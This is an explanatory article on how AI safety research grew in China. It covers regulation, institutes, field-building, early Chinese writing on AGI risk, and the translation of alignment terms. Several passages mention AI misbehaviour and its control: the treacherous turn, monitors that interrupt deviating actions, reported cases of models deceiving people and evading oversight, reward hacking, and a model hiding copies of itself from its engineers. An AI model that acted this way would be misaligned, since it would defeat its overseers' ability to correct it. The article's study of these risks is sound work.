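# AI safety research in China: how the community grew, and the fellowships and translations meant to build it

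## What counts as AI safety research in China, and why some people set out to build it

AI safety research is work on preventing harm from artificial intelligence systems. In China a few scientists began to warn about the dangers of very capable AI in the late 2010s, and by 2026 the country had research institutes, company teams and a steady flow of technical papers on the subject. A small number of people tried to speed up this growth by running courses and fellowships for Chinese science and engineering students and by translating technical writing on AI safety into Chinese. This kind of work is called field-building, which means informing, training, funding and connecting people so that a research field grows.

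How large the Chinese field is depends on what one counts, because the Chinese term is wider than the English one.

### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety, or protection from accidents, and security, or protection from attackers. DigiChina notes in *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) that the same two characters appear in the Chinese terms for national security and cybersecurity. The word is also politically important, since balancing development and *anquan* is one of Xi Jinping's core messages. When officials use it at international AI safety summits, they clearly mean what English speakers mean by AI safety, but its meaning is less settled within China. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, published a framework for AI *anquan* in 2018,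 before today's AI safety community had taken shape.

Wagner, Siddiqui, Godek and colleagues (2025), who compiled the *China x AI Reference list*, warn that machine translation cannot convey why an official document uses one term rather than another, and that the government's own English versions sometimes differ meaningfully from the Chinese.

In China, at least four kinds of work are called AI safety research. Regulators focus mostly on content safety, which means keeping a model's output within legal, political and social limits. The clearest example is a national standard that took effect in November 2025. According to Alex Colville of the China Media Project, which researches Chinese media and information policy, it requires developers to guard against 31 listed risks, keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update the bank at least once a month. Violations of "core socialist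 values" top the list, but other entries would be familiar in any country. An earlier version, translated into English by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, includes algorithmic bias, leaks of personal data and copyright infringement, along with guidelines on how a model should answer questions about China's political system. The first draft of that earlier version also mentioned deception by AI systems and biological weapons as long-term risks, but the first draft of the national standard did not.

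Cybersecurity is the protection of computers and networks from attack, including attacks that use AI. For example, *AI Safety in China #24*, an issue of a newsletter by the Beijing social enterprise Concordia AI, reports that a major state-affiliated think tank tested coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyber-attacks.

Robustness and interpretability are older technical subjects. A robust model keeps working properly when its input is unusual or hostile. Interpretability research studies what happens inside a model when it produces an answer, and Quanshi Zhang's laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University works in this area.

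Frontier AI safety deals with severe risks from the most capable general-purpose models, such as large-scale misuse and loss of control, where people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. It includes alignment (*duiqi*, 对齐), the problem of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, at the 2025 World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai, Concordia AI and the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab presented a strategy for reducing such risks, and the lab published the results of its own frontier risk tests.

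In practice the four overlap, often in the same document or committee. The second version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, released by the cybersecurity standards committee TC260 in September 2025, keeps the Communist Party's concern with "information content risks" and adds the misuse of AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Lab, chairs an AI safety group that first met in March 2026, where he called for anticipating frontier risks. *AI Safety in China #26* reports that the group's vice-chairs come from CAICT, the national computer emergency response team, a police research institute and an information security evaluation centre, which puts most of them on the security side of *anquan*.

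Observers disagree about how much these overlaps mean. Colville disputes the view of Matt Sheehan and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment that Chinese thinking on safety is moving closer to that of the international research community. Colville asked three leading Chinese chatbots about Uyghur cultural exchange programmes. Two gave a stock answer praising the government, and the third named some programmes but steered towards official ones. His test is good evidence that content control remains in force, but it has little bearing on whether Chinese scientists also worry about loss of control. Chinese safety concerns seem to have broadened, though reports from 2026 suggest that the newer risks still get less priority than the older ones. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, the Asia Society found that regulators still focused mainly on information security and content, and that the leading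 Chinese AI companies generally treated safety as a compliance matter rather than a research priority of its own. The think tank that tested the coding models ranks loss of control as a medium-to-low priority for governance because it considers the risk unlikely in the near term.

### Who employs safety researchers

University groups, such as Peking University's Alignment and Interaction Research Lab, publish technical papers and train graduate students. State-backed laboratories, chiefly Shanghai AI Lab and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), also do research, and BAAI brings Chinese and foreign scientists together at its annual conference. Ministry think tanks like CAICT evaluate models and advise the officials who write the rules. Companies hire people to test their models and to satisfy regulators. DeepSeek, for example, has advertised compliance work under the title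 "AGI Legal Counsel". Social enterprises, which are businesses with a public purpose, can take on work that doesn't clearly belong to any of these groups. One of them, Concordia AI, publishes the newsletter *AI Safety in China*, surveys the field every year and runs a platform for monitoring frontier risks, whose second version appeared in July 2026. Eight universities, laboratories and think tanks were the founding members of CnAISDA, China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes.

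### How field-building is supposed to work

Field-builders think of a career as a sequence of stages. A student hears of the problem, perhaps from a translated article or a lecture, and studies it in a reading group or a course. She then does research under someone who knows the subject, often on a fellowship (a selective programme of limited length), before finding a paid post. At every stage, some people drop out because they lose interest or lack the skills, and others because there is no place for them. The number who get through a stage is therefore the smaller of the number of people ready for it and the number of places available.

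Suppose, using invented numbers, that 2,000 students read about AI safety in a year. Of these, 100 finish a course, and 20 of those are ready for supervised research. Supervisors have places for 12, and 9 of the 12 become employable, but employers have only 3 posts.

| Invented case | Readers | Finish a course | Ready for research | Supervised places | Employable | Posts | Hired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
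| Starting point | 2,000 | 100 | 20 | 12 | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| Twice the readers | 4,000 | 200 | 40 | 12 | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| More posts | 2,000 | 100 | 20 | 12 | 9 | 15 | 9 |
| More posts and supervisors | 2,000 | 100 | 20 | 20 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

Doubling the readership doesn't increase the number of hires, because the three posts were already full. Adding twelve posts triples the number of hires, after which the limit is a shortage of supervisors. More readers would help only in the last row, where supervisors take everyone who is ready, and only if places and posts grew too. A programme that reports how many people it reached has measured the first column, which is a poor guide to the last unless the columns between are also known.

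In practice, the number of jobs is less fixed than this. A larger pool of candidates lets employers choose better people, and an established researcher can create work for others. 80,000 Hours is a career-advice charity that came out of effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good. Its review *China-related AI safety and governance* notes that senior scientists in China can join any well-resourced laboratory and start a safety project there, even if the laboratory doesn't already work on safety. Funding is still a limit. In 2023 China's main state funder of basic research offered six grants of 500,000 yuan (about $70,000) each for research on large models, and two of the six topics bore directly on safety. Wagner and colleagues call this a very small stream of funding. They suspect that laboratories spend more themselves, but know of no systematic study of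 safety funding in China.

### The case for building the field in China

The simplest argument for building AI safety research in China is that many of the people able to do it are Chinese. For the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (September 2026), Damien Ma and Binyi Yang sampled more than 10,000 researchers with papers at the 2025 NeurIPS conference, one of the most selective in machine learning. They found that 57 per cent had taken their first degree in China, up from 46 per cent in 2022, compared with 13 per cent in the United States. 41 per cent worked in China and 34 per cent in the United States, whereas in 2022 the United States had led by 46 per cent to 27. In a smaller sample from 2019, cited in Sheehan and Zhuang's *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (2025), American institutions employed 59 per cent of the researchers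 and Chinese ones 11 per cent. A separate count by *The Economist*, reported in City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*, put about 37 per cent of top researchers in China and found that half of those presenting at the 2025 conference had started their careers there.

These are shares of all AI researchers at a single conference, not of safety researchers specifically, and a first degree is only a rough guide to where someone comes from. They are still relevant to where to recruit. Sheehan and Zhuang traced 100 Chinese-origin researchers who were working in the United States in 2019 and found 87 still there six years later, so courses in America and Britain can reach some researchers from China. Those courses miss people who never leave China, and that group is growing. In the 2025 sample, 69 per cent of the Chinese-origin authors worked in China, up from 57 per cent in 2022. The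 Hoover Institution examined 356 researchers named on DeepSeek's main papers and found that more than half had never held an affiliation outside China. Teaching such people about alignment means reaching them in China, and mostly in Chinese.

The wide use of Chinese open-weight models is another argument for building safety research in China. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone can download, run and modify it. A company cannot recall a model that thousands of people have already copied, so its engineers have to apply what they know about safety before release. Chinese models accounted for 41 per cent of language-model downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, between February 2025 and February 2026, against 36.5 per cent for American ones, according to DonanımHaber's *Çin'in açık kaynaklı yapay zekâ stratejisi meyve verdi*. A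 Stanford analysis of the year to August 2025 found a much narrower lead, 17.1 per cent of all downloads to 15.8, as The Decoder reported in *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*. In Hugging Face's report of late 2026, most of the site's most popular open models are Chinese. The report estimates that the best open models match the performance of closed ones two to five months later, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2-5个月* (2026). Developers have built more than 170,000 further models on Alibaba's Qwen family alone.

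The other main argument is that international agreements on AI safety need people on both sides who can judge what a model can do and whether a test of it means anything. 80,000 Hours treats the reduction of catastrophic risk as a global public good: everyone benefits when a country or company holds back for the sake of safety, but the disadvantage falls on the one that holds back, so each does too little. Agreements can correct this, as they did for the ozone layer. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, which covers US-China dialogue on AI safety, argues that a lack of specialised capacity to evaluate frontier models makes even talks with political backing hard to turn into a lasting process. It finds that no single American institution is clearly responsible for model evaluation, and that China has a parallel problem. 80,000 Hours guessed that only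 about 100 people worldwide worked full-time on coordination between China and the West on AI safety and governance in 2021, a rough figure that is now five years old.

### The case for caution

80,000 Hours recommends a career in improving coordination between China and the West only to people who are an unusually good fit, and it describes its investigation as shallow. It expects the median person who tries this to have little impact. To make a difference, someone must be in the right place when decisions are made and have the judgement to improve them. The stakes of AI must also turn out to be large, and the coordination problem must be solvable, but not without deliberate effort. 80,000 Hours recommends the career because the effect could be very large if all of this holds.

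Safety training can also do harm, because it teaches people to build and adjust large models, and employers want those skills for other reasons. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a model on people's judgements of its answers, is an alignment method that also made chatbots far more useful and easier to sell. 80,000 Hours warns that a safety researcher at a leading Chinese company might reduce risk, or might just speed up the technology and worsen the race between developers. The same concern applies to American companies, but it is stronger wherever safety jobs are scarce, since fellows who can't find one will probably take ordinary jobs in AI development. Some of the same methods also serve censorship. Chinese developers filter training data and test their models with hostile questions to meet the content standard.

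Foreign involvement brings suspicion from both the Chinese and US governments. China has required foreign non-profit groups to register with the police since 2017, so foreign money for a student programme is a sensitive matter whatever the programme teaches. In March 2021 it sanctioned several European researchers and institutions, including the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a leading think tank on the country. The US government has placed trade restrictions on BAAI and on companies including Huawei and Z.ai, and working at one of them may harm a researcher's later chances of working with American partners. In a 2021 survey that Sheehan and Zhuang cite, 42 per cent of university researchers in the United States who identified as Chinese said they felt racially profiled by the US government. Students who join a foreign-backed programme therefore take on a risk that its organisers may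 not face.

Clumsy outreach could do damage that outlasts the programme. If Chinese scientists or officials first meet the idea of catastrophic AI risk as a foreign campaign, or as a pretext for holding China back, they will be less receptive to better arguments later. 80,000 Hours warns more generally that one person acting alone on a mistaken judgement can harm the whole field, and it advises people to consult widely before acting, even when they feel sure. It also thinks that anyone without strong Chinese and cultural familiarity will struggle in roles based in China, and that citizenship matters most in work close to the government.

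## The first Chinese writing on the risks of general AI, up to 2021

Chinese scientists and philosophers wrote about machines that might escape human control before anyone ran a course or fellowship to interest them in the subject. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces CnAISDA to the scientists' warnings of the late 2010s, but a few articles are older. In 2015 Huang Tiejun, a computer scientist at Peking University, asked in the newspaper *China Reading Weekly* whether people could build a "superbrain". He saw no fundamental barrier to a machine that matched or surpassed the human brain, and thought the world would know by 2025 whether machines could surpass people. According to *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, a newsletter essay on Huang and two other scientists, he hoped such a machine would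 be less "psychologically narrow-minded" than humanity, though he admitted he might be too optimistic.

English speakers mostly use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) for a single system that can do the whole range of intellectual work. A common Chinese term, *qiang rengong zhineng* (强人工智能), literally means "strong AI", and several authors took it to imply a conscious mind, which made some of them less worried. The 2016 essay *“强人工智能”将如何改变世界* (How "Strong AI" Will Change the World) treats AlphaGo, which had just beaten a champion at the board game Go, as a mere tool because it had no intentions or experiences. On this view, losing control of such a machine would be much like losing control of an aircraft, a dam or a nuclear plant.

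Han Shuifa, a philosopher at Peking University, accepted in *人工智能时代的人文主义* (Humanism in the Age of AI, 2019) that an AI superior to people in every respect might dominate, enslave or even destroy them. But he objected to the defeatism he found in popular opinion, and argued that people increase their own intellectual abilities as they invent and improve AI.

### Zhao Tingyang's essay on superintelligence

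Zhao Tingyang, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, wrote a long essay on the risks of general AI that Jeffrey Ding, then a graduate student at Oxford, translated into English in 2018. In *The Bostrom of China?*, Ding compared Zhao with Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* had drawn wide attention to the risk of machines far more capable than people. Ding had never heard of Zhao until a friend sent him the essay, and he hoped it would end the "fiction" that nobody in China was discussing AI ethics. Noema's *Applying Ancient Chinese Philosophy To Artificial Intelligence* reports that few of the Chinese discussions of AI ethics had reached Western-language media.

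Zhao separates near-term worries from long-term ones. The near-term worries are a paradox about self-driving cars (which he distinguishes from the trolley problem), unemployment, people's estrangement from one another, and AI weapons. In the long term, he regards superintelligence as an existential risk to humanity.

In *How Could AI Develop Its Self-consciousness?*, Zhao argues that the danger lies in self-consciousness, not in great ability alone. A machine that could reflect on its own system would know how to remake that system under new rules, especially if it could invent a language as powerful as a human one. He reasons that every useful machine outdoes people at something, and that a program that beats everyone at Go threatens nobody. He also does not expect a machine to become conscious merely by getting better at its work. In his view, fish and viruses have evolved to near perfection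 without becoming a higher kind of being, and a computer cannot step outside the rules its programmers gave it. Just as the logician Kurt Gödel had to devise a special technique to make a mathematical system refer to itself, scientists would have to build self-reflection into a machine on purpose. Zhao thinks they may well do so, because what is rational for each person does not add up to what is rational for humanity.

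Zhao proposes three minimum conditions for safety. People would need practically boundless energy, for example from extremely efficient solar power, so that they and a superintelligence would not compete for it. Engineers would need to fit each AI system with a kind of bomb that destroys the system if it tries to modify its own programming. And the world would need a new politics based on the old Chinese idea of *tianxia* (天下), "all under heaven", a world order that treats nobody as an outsider.

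Bostrom's argument differs most from Zhao's on consciousness. In *Superintelligence* he leaves open whether such a machine would have any experiences, and argues that the danger comes from great ability combined with a badly chosen goal. A system whose only goal was to make paperclips would have reason to gather resources and prevent people from switching it off, whether or not it was self-aware. Even with abundant energy, it would have reason to seek more, since it could always turn more energy into more paperclips. The self-destruct device is closer to Bostrom's thinking, because he discusses tripwires that shut a system down when it shows signs of dangerous behaviour. He doubts that such controls would hold for long against a machine more intelligent than the people controlling it. Both men worry about rivalry between those who build AI, but Zhao wants to reorganise world politics to deal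 with it, while Bostrom mainly looks to collaboration between developers.

Zhao's view implies that very capable systems stay safe until someone gives them self-awareness, so forbidding that step would be enough, whereas Bostrom's implies that ordinary progress in AI brings the danger closer whether or not anyone is working on machine consciousness. Later evidence favours Bostrom. Singer and colleagues cite reports by American developers that models deceived people, feigned agreement with human values or got round oversight, all of which could be observed without settling whether the models were conscious.

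### The Beijing AI Principles

In May 2019, BAAI published the Beijing AI Principles with Peking University, Tsinghua University, two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and an industry alliance. Zeng Yi, a professor at the Academy's Institute of Automation and head of BAAI's research centre for AI ethics and safety, helped lead the work.

Most of the fifteen principles cover matters such as privacy, fairness, informed consent and employment. Three bear on severe risks. One calls for developers to keep improving the robustness, reliability and controllability of their systems, and another calls for international cooperation to avoid a "malicious AI race". The last, on long-term planning, encourages continuous research on the potential risks of AGI and superintelligence. A major Chinese institute had therefore publicly endorsed research on long-term risk two years before the best-known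 technical paper on it. The endorsement was brief and non-binding, with no description of the risks, no one named to study them and no funding promised.

A year later, the field that the principles encouraged still seemed to be missing. *人工智能风险研究* (Research on AI Risk), published in a Chinese journal, described it in the subtitle as an area that urgently needed opening up (Wang, 2020). Wang Yanyu, who studies the history and strategy of science at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, counted strong AI among the major future risks. He doubted that ethical constraints or corporate self-regulation could contain the risks of AI, and called on scholars to establish a specialised field with its own principles of analysis and classification of risks.

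### The 2021 paper on technical countermeasures

In June 2021 a journal of the Chinese Academy of Engineering published *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2021), by seven researchers at Peking University. The last two listed were Huang Tiejun and Gao Wen, senior figures in Chinese computer science. In the Chinese original, *针对强人工智能安全风险的技术应对策略*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) admit that China lagged somewhat behind international work on AGI safety. They write that Chinese universities and companies concentrated on developing AI and rarely paid attention to making AGI safe.

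They also describe a disagreement among leading Chinese scientists about whether AGI was near, or even desirable. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University thought that real AI was still far off, and the mathematician Xu Zongben expected it to take decades. Early in 2018 Zhou Zhihua, a machine-learning researcher, argued that mainstream scientists were not aiming at AGI, and he advised against pursuing it because of the dangers. Huang replied in the next issue of the same journal that nobody could stop the evolution of intelligence. His part in the 2021 paper is consistent with this, since its authors want people to build AGI and prepare for it.

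Liu and colleagues find three sources of risk. The first is that people can't explain how a model reaches its answers. A doctor using an AI diagnosis can estimate how often the system is right, but can't tell which features of the patient led to the result, or whether something irrelevant interfered. The second is unreliable algorithms and hardware. Liu and colleagues cite a European rocket that failed because a number was too large for the hardware to store, and the Wall Street "flash crash", which they blame on faulty assumptions in an automated system. The third is "autonomous consciousness", by which they mean a system that designs the rules of its own development and improves itself repeatedly until people no longer understand it.

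To assess these risks, they propose looking at a system's abilities, motives and behaviour. The critical point for abilities comes when computers can design AI themselves. On motives, they borrow Bostrom's idea of a "treacherous turn", in which a machine obeys people while it is weak and stops once it is strong. Good behaviour in early tests would therefore not guarantee good behaviour later. They compare this problem to hiring an agent who can devise their own strategies, and conclude that methods based on behaviour may fail.

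For the research stage, they propose making models easier to explain, limiting what an AGI may do, and setting common standards for model design, training, data and safety. The limits on action are the most concrete proposal. Since engineers can't easily constrain how a complex model reasons about values, explicit rules would apply to each action it takes. A separate monitor would watch the sequence of actions and interrupt any that departed from the intended values.

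For AGI in use, they recommend guarding against human misuse and careless design, and then shaping what the system wants. Here they follow Bostrom closely and list his four approaches:

| Approach | How it works | Difficulty the authors see |
|---|---|---|
| Direct specification | State the rules or the desired result | Words such as "harm" are hard to define, and a machine told to keep people smiling might stimulate their facial muscles |
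| Domesticity | Give the system modest ambitions | None given |
| Augmentation | Start with an agent that has good motives and make it more intelligent | The motives may not survive the change |
| Indirect normativity | Let the system work out the standards by a set procedure | None given |

They then consider giving a machine human values, either through evolutionary algorithms, which generate many candidate rules and keep the ones that score best, or through reinforcement learning, which trains a system by reward. They concede that human values took thousands of years of evolution to form and would be very hard to reproduce. They conclude that if AI begins to improve itself rapidly, disaster is the certain default outcome, so people must design a controlled version of that process. Bostrom put the claim about disaster more cautiously, as a question.

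The paper has 23 references, few of them about AI safety in this sense, and it draws much more on Bostrom's philosophy than on the technical research that followed. It cites *Superintelligence* five times, and it borrows from Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* the image of machine abilities as a rising sea that covers the land of human skills. It mentions *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* only once, as an example of foreign interest in the subject. That 2016 paper, by Dario Amodei and colleagues, turned worries about AI safety into research questions for machine learning.

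*What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* describes Liu and colleagues' paper as one of the earliest substantial Chinese discussions of AGI, with three sources of risk that roughly match categories Western researchers already used. But the essay also criticizes the paper as meandering and in places confused. Liu and colleagues want to make models easier to explain through meta-learning, in which a system learns how to learn, although a more abstract mechanism might well be harder to explain. They also hope meta-learning will help AGI develop something like human consciousness, even though they have just listed consciousness as a source of danger. These criticisms are fair, and the paper is better evidence of which problems Liu and colleagues took seriously than of progress in solving them.

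### Why it mattered that the authors advised the government

Huang and Gao both sat on a committee that advises the Chinese government on AI strategy, and their paper came out of a Chinese Academy of Engineering consulting project on the safety and controllability of AI. Singer and colleagues explain that academics are often the main channel through which policy ideas reach Chinese leaders. A warning from these two men could have more influence than the same warning from a student group or a foreign charity, and it made the subject more respectable for younger scientists. They recommended that China follow international discussions of AGI policy, explore its own policy in more depth, cooperate with other countries and train more people, especially at home. This training was meant to cover AGI as a whole, not safety specifically, and to include entrepreneurs and managers.

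Public statements by Chinese experts need to be read with some care, since few experts will openly contradict the Party. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* argues that the statements still deserve to be taken seriously, because experts have considerable freedom where the leadership has not yet settled its view, and because these scientists mostly spoke in Chinese to Chinese audiences, so they were unlikely to be speaking mainly to impress foreigners.

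Their influence on policy at the time is harder to establish. The paper directly before theirs in the journal, Zhu and Wang's *基于人工智能的内容安全发展战略研究* (2021), proposed a three-step national strategy for content safety and large facilities for simulating battles over public opinion. Content safety was much closer to existing policy than the risks of general AI were. Singer and colleagues credit international events of 2023 with making frontier safety a legitimate policy priority in China, which suggests that the 2021 paper on general AI had not done so on its own.

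### What Chinese safety researchers worked on

In a talk in February 2022, Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI cited the paper by Huang, Gao and their colleagues, and Huang's endorsement of the Chinese edition of Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*, as signs of growing interest. But she said that many Chinese safety researchers worked on robustness and interpretability rather than on topics closer to alignment, such as specifying goals.

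For example, making the machine that stimulates people's facial muscles more robust would only make it do the wrong thing more reliably. Interpretability might reveal what it was planning, but someone would still have to work out how to tell it what people wanted.

Researchers could also have practical reasons to study robustness and interpretability, whatever their views on AGI. A carmaker needs a vision system that still recognises a road sign with a sticker on it, and a hospital wants to know why a model recommends a treatment. Zhu and Wang list both defence against hostile inputs and explainable AI among the technologies that content safety required. Specifying goals was less pressing for the narrow systems of the time, because a program that sorts images into labelled categories already has a simple goal.

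Ng was giving an informed impression rather than a count, and she worked for an organisation that wanted more alignment research in China. Her description does fit the 2021 paper, whose authors knew of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* but did not use its research questions.

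## Translating technical safety work into Chinese, 2018 to 2026

A Chinese student who wanted to work on the questions about goals and values that Ng found neglected in 2022 would have had to read mostly in English, though volunteers, commercial publishers and Concordia AI had translated some of the material.

### Newsletters, books and papers

Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, sent out the first *Alignment Newsletter* on 9 April 2018. Each issue summarised new alignment research and added an opinion on it. Within a year Xiaohu Zhu, the founder of a small research group called CSAGI, had offered to translate it into Mandarin, and Shah posted Zhu's translations on the newsletter's page. This seems to be the first regular translation of alignment research into Chinese.

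The English edition had 889 subscribers in April 2019. Shah's *Alignment Newsletter Three Year Retrospective* (2021) gives 2,443, of whom about 39 per cent opened a typical issue, and the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Alignment Newsletter* gives more than 2,600 for May 2022. Neither gives a figure for the Chinese edition. Shah was unsure how much good even the English edition did. In 2019 he picked 25 subscribers at random and found it very hard to work out why the ones he didn't already know had signed up.

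Zhu's readers also got one researcher's view of the field. By 2021 Shah was explaining more of the jargon and giving more examples, which suits people who won't go on to read the English paper. But he was covering fewer papers and choosing them partly by how well they fitted his understanding of alignment, and he cautioned that the newsletter had become a worse overview of the field. Unlike English readers, people who read only Chinese probably had little to compare it with.

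Commercial publishers brought out Chinese editions of several books for general readers, including Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* and *The Precipice*, in which the philosopher Toby Ord treats AI as one of several threats to humanity's survival. Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* is the closest of these books to technical alignment work. It proposes that machines should start out uncertain about what people want and learn it from how people behave. According to Ng, BAAI's chairman Zhang Hongjiang and Huang Tiejun both endorsed the Chinese edition in 2021, and Zhang discussed the book and AGI safety with Russell at a leading Chinese AI conference.

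The English subtitle of Russell's book is *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. The Chinese edition is called *AI新生*, roughly "The New Life of AI", and its subtitle refers to cracking the code of "human-machine coexistence" (人机共存). Someone who saw only the Chinese cover might not guess that the book is about losing control of machines. Nobody seems to have published Chinese sales figures for any of these books.

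Concordia AI translated several alignment works around 2022 to advertise a lecture series on the subject. Ng mentioned these translations but did not list them or say how many people had read them.

### How a translation is made and reaches readers

Book publishers need to sell copies, so they favour famous authors and general subjects, and a technical paper has little chance of becoming a book. After choosing a text, the publisher buys the Chinese rights. In mainland China, only state-licensed publishers can issue books, and their editors check manuscripts for political problems as well as mistakes. Translators of papers and web essays avoid most of this process. They need the author's permission, unless the copyright licence already allows reuse, and can publish within days.

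Next, a careful translator settles the terms in a glossary, with one Chinese expression for each English term, and prints the English in brackets at first use so that readers can search for it. One example is "agent" in the sentence "A corrigible agent does not resist shutdown." A general dictionary gives *daili* (代理), but this means a deputy or a proxy, and programmers use it for proxy servers. AI researchers usually write *zhinengti* (智能体), "intelligent entity". With *daili*, the sentence would still be grammatical, but an engineer might think it was about networks.

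For this reason a translation also needs a reviewer who knows the subject. 80,000 Hours reports that the Chinese versions of *Life 3.0* and *Human Compatible* both had translation advisers, and it suggests the role to native Mandarin speakers. But it warns that full-time jobs of this kind focused on AI safety could be hard to find, and recommends looking at contract work too.

Books reach readers through shops, and shorter texts mostly through WeChat and Zhihu. On WeChat, China's main messaging app, public accounts send articles to their followers, who pass them on to friends and group chats. This makes it the better platform for announcements, such as a lecture. Zhihu is a question-and-answer site where people can find old articles by searching, so it is better for keeping texts available. WeChat articles generally can't link to outside websites except through a single link at the bottom,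 so an essay with fifty links loses nearly all of them unless the translator writes out the references. Both platforms have to remove forbidden content, so a passage on AI and political power could get a whole article taken down, even if the rest was purely technical.

### Five terms in Chinese

| English term | Chinese in use | Literal meaning | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
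| AI safety | 人工智能安全, AI安全 | AI safety or security | Protection from harm | The difference between accidents and attacks |
| Alignment | 对齐, 价值对齐 | Lining up; value alignment | Matching a system to something | Whether to match intentions or values |
| Corrigibility | 可纠正性, 可修正性 | Ability to be corrected | People can change the system | The system does not resist the change |
| Reward hacking | 奖励黑客, 奖励作弊 | Reward hacker; reward cheating | The reward is undeserved | There need be no intruder and no dishonest intent |
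| Interpretability | 可解释性 | Ability to be explained | Making sense of a model | The difference between studying its workings and justifying its answers |

The double meaning of *anquan* makes it harder to find the right teaching material. Google Cloud offers a three-hour beginners' course in Chinese on protecting AI systems from attack, but calls the subject *AI anquanxing* (AI 安全性) and translates the company's Secure AI Framework as 安全 AI 框架, which could equally mean "Safe AI Framework". A student hoping to learn about loss of control might well enrol by mistake. One remedy is to add a second word that clarifies the meaning. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #1*, the forum that Concordia AI co-hosted at BAAI's conference in June 2023 was titled AI安全与对齐, "AI Safety and Alignment".

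*Duiqi* is an everyday word for lining things up, such as text on a page, and staff at Chinese technology companies also use it for getting colleagues to agree. It doesn't specify what the machine should line up with. The longer form *jiazhi duiqi* (价值对齐), "value alignment", specifies values, which is too narrow. A model that misunderstands an instruction and deletes a user's files has failed to do what the user intended, but nobody's values are in dispute. The longer form also shares the word *jiazhi* with the "core socialist values" of the content rules, which makes it easy to confuse alignment with political compliance.

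Chinese writers have disagreed about the term "alignment". Liu Yongmou, a philosopher at Renmin University, questioned in a newspaper article whether alignment was necessary at all. A Chinese practitioner replied in *Interpretations and Reflections on AI Alignment (Gemini 2.5 Pro Translated Version)*, which includes a summary of Liu's article by GPT-4. According to the summary, Liu argues that human values differ and keep changing, and that an AI pet dog ought to align with pet dogs, not with people. The practitioner thought Liu had no consistent definition of alignment and proposed six levels of it, from hand-written rules, through explainable and human-like behaviour, to superhuman reasoning that the AI must explain to people. The third level includes eliminating "hallucinations", a model's confident false statements. This definition covers most of what makes a model good, which is much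 broader than the usual meaning of alignment.

Corrigibility probably loses the most in translation. In English-language alignment research, a corrigible system is one that doesn't resist, deceive or manipulate the people who try to correct it or switch it off. *Ke jiuzheng xing* (可纠正性) means only that something can be corrected. A model that hides copies of itself from its engineers would still fit that description if they eventually caught and retrained it. The English word also literally means "correctable", but it is rare enough that readers will look for a definition, which they may not do for the ordinary Chinese term.

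Reward hacking happens when a system earns a high reward in a way that its designers didn't want. For example, a cleaning robot that is rewarded whenever its camera detects no dirt might learn to cover the camera. One Chinese translation, *jiangli heike* (奖励黑客), uses the usual word for a computer hacker, so a newcomer may picture an outsider breaking into the robot, especially in a text about *anquan* (安全), which can mean either safety or security. Another, *jiangli zuobi* (奖励作弊), uses the word for cheating in an exam. This is closer, since the robot gets the reward without cleaning, but it suggests that the robot knows it is breaking a rule.

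Chinese mostly uses *ke jieshi xing* (可解释性) for both interpretability and explainability, which some English writers separate. A bank that tells a customer which facts lowered her credit score has explained a decision without examining the inside of its model. "Mechanistic interpretability", which does examine the inside, is sometimes translated as 机械可解释性, but 机械 means "mechanical" in the sense of machinery. 机制可解释性 is better because 机制 means "mechanism". These terms are clear when the translator adds the English and a one-sentence definition.

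### The argument for translating courses first

In 2022 a fund linked to effective altruism named translation among the winning ideas in a competition for new projects. The proposal was to start by translating the movement's introductory website, the "key ideas" series by 80,000 Hours, and *The Precipice*. One advocate of alignment teaching objected that course material on alignment, especially AGI Safety Fundamentals, should come first.

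AGI Safety Fundamentals was an online programme run by EA Cambridge, an effective altruism group. Richard Ngo designed the curriculum, and his *AGI Safety Fundamentals curriculum and application* (2021) describes readings for discussion in small groups. He expected them to be most useful to people with a background in mathematics, computer science or machine learning, but wanted people who knew no machine learning to be able to follow them too.

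The objection rested on the number of steps between a general text and a career in alignment. A reader who wants to do good must come to like the ideas of effective altruism, then conclude that alignment is important, and then decide to work on it. If one reader in five continued at each step, to use an invented figure, 8 out of 1,000 would decide to work on alignment. They would then ask where to start, and the advocate believed that Mandarin speakers would find few structured ways to learn, if any. A course in Chinese would help those eight people, as well as students who had become interested in alignment without ever hearing of effective altruism.

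This is a good argument for science students, but it understates the work involved. The programme's 2021 cohort had around 150 participants and 25 facilitators. A Chinese course of that size would have needed 25 people who could lead a discussion of alignment in Chinese, at a time when few people in China worked on the subject. Translators would also have had to keep up with revisions, since Ngo marked one version of the curriculum obsolete and pointed readers to a new one for 2023. Someone would have had to ask the readings' many authors for permission.

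General books last longer, and they reach officials, editors and managers who would never join a weekly reading group. *The Precipice* was a reasonable choice for those readers, but a poor substitute for a course if the aim was to train researchers.

### Whether Chinese readers still need translations

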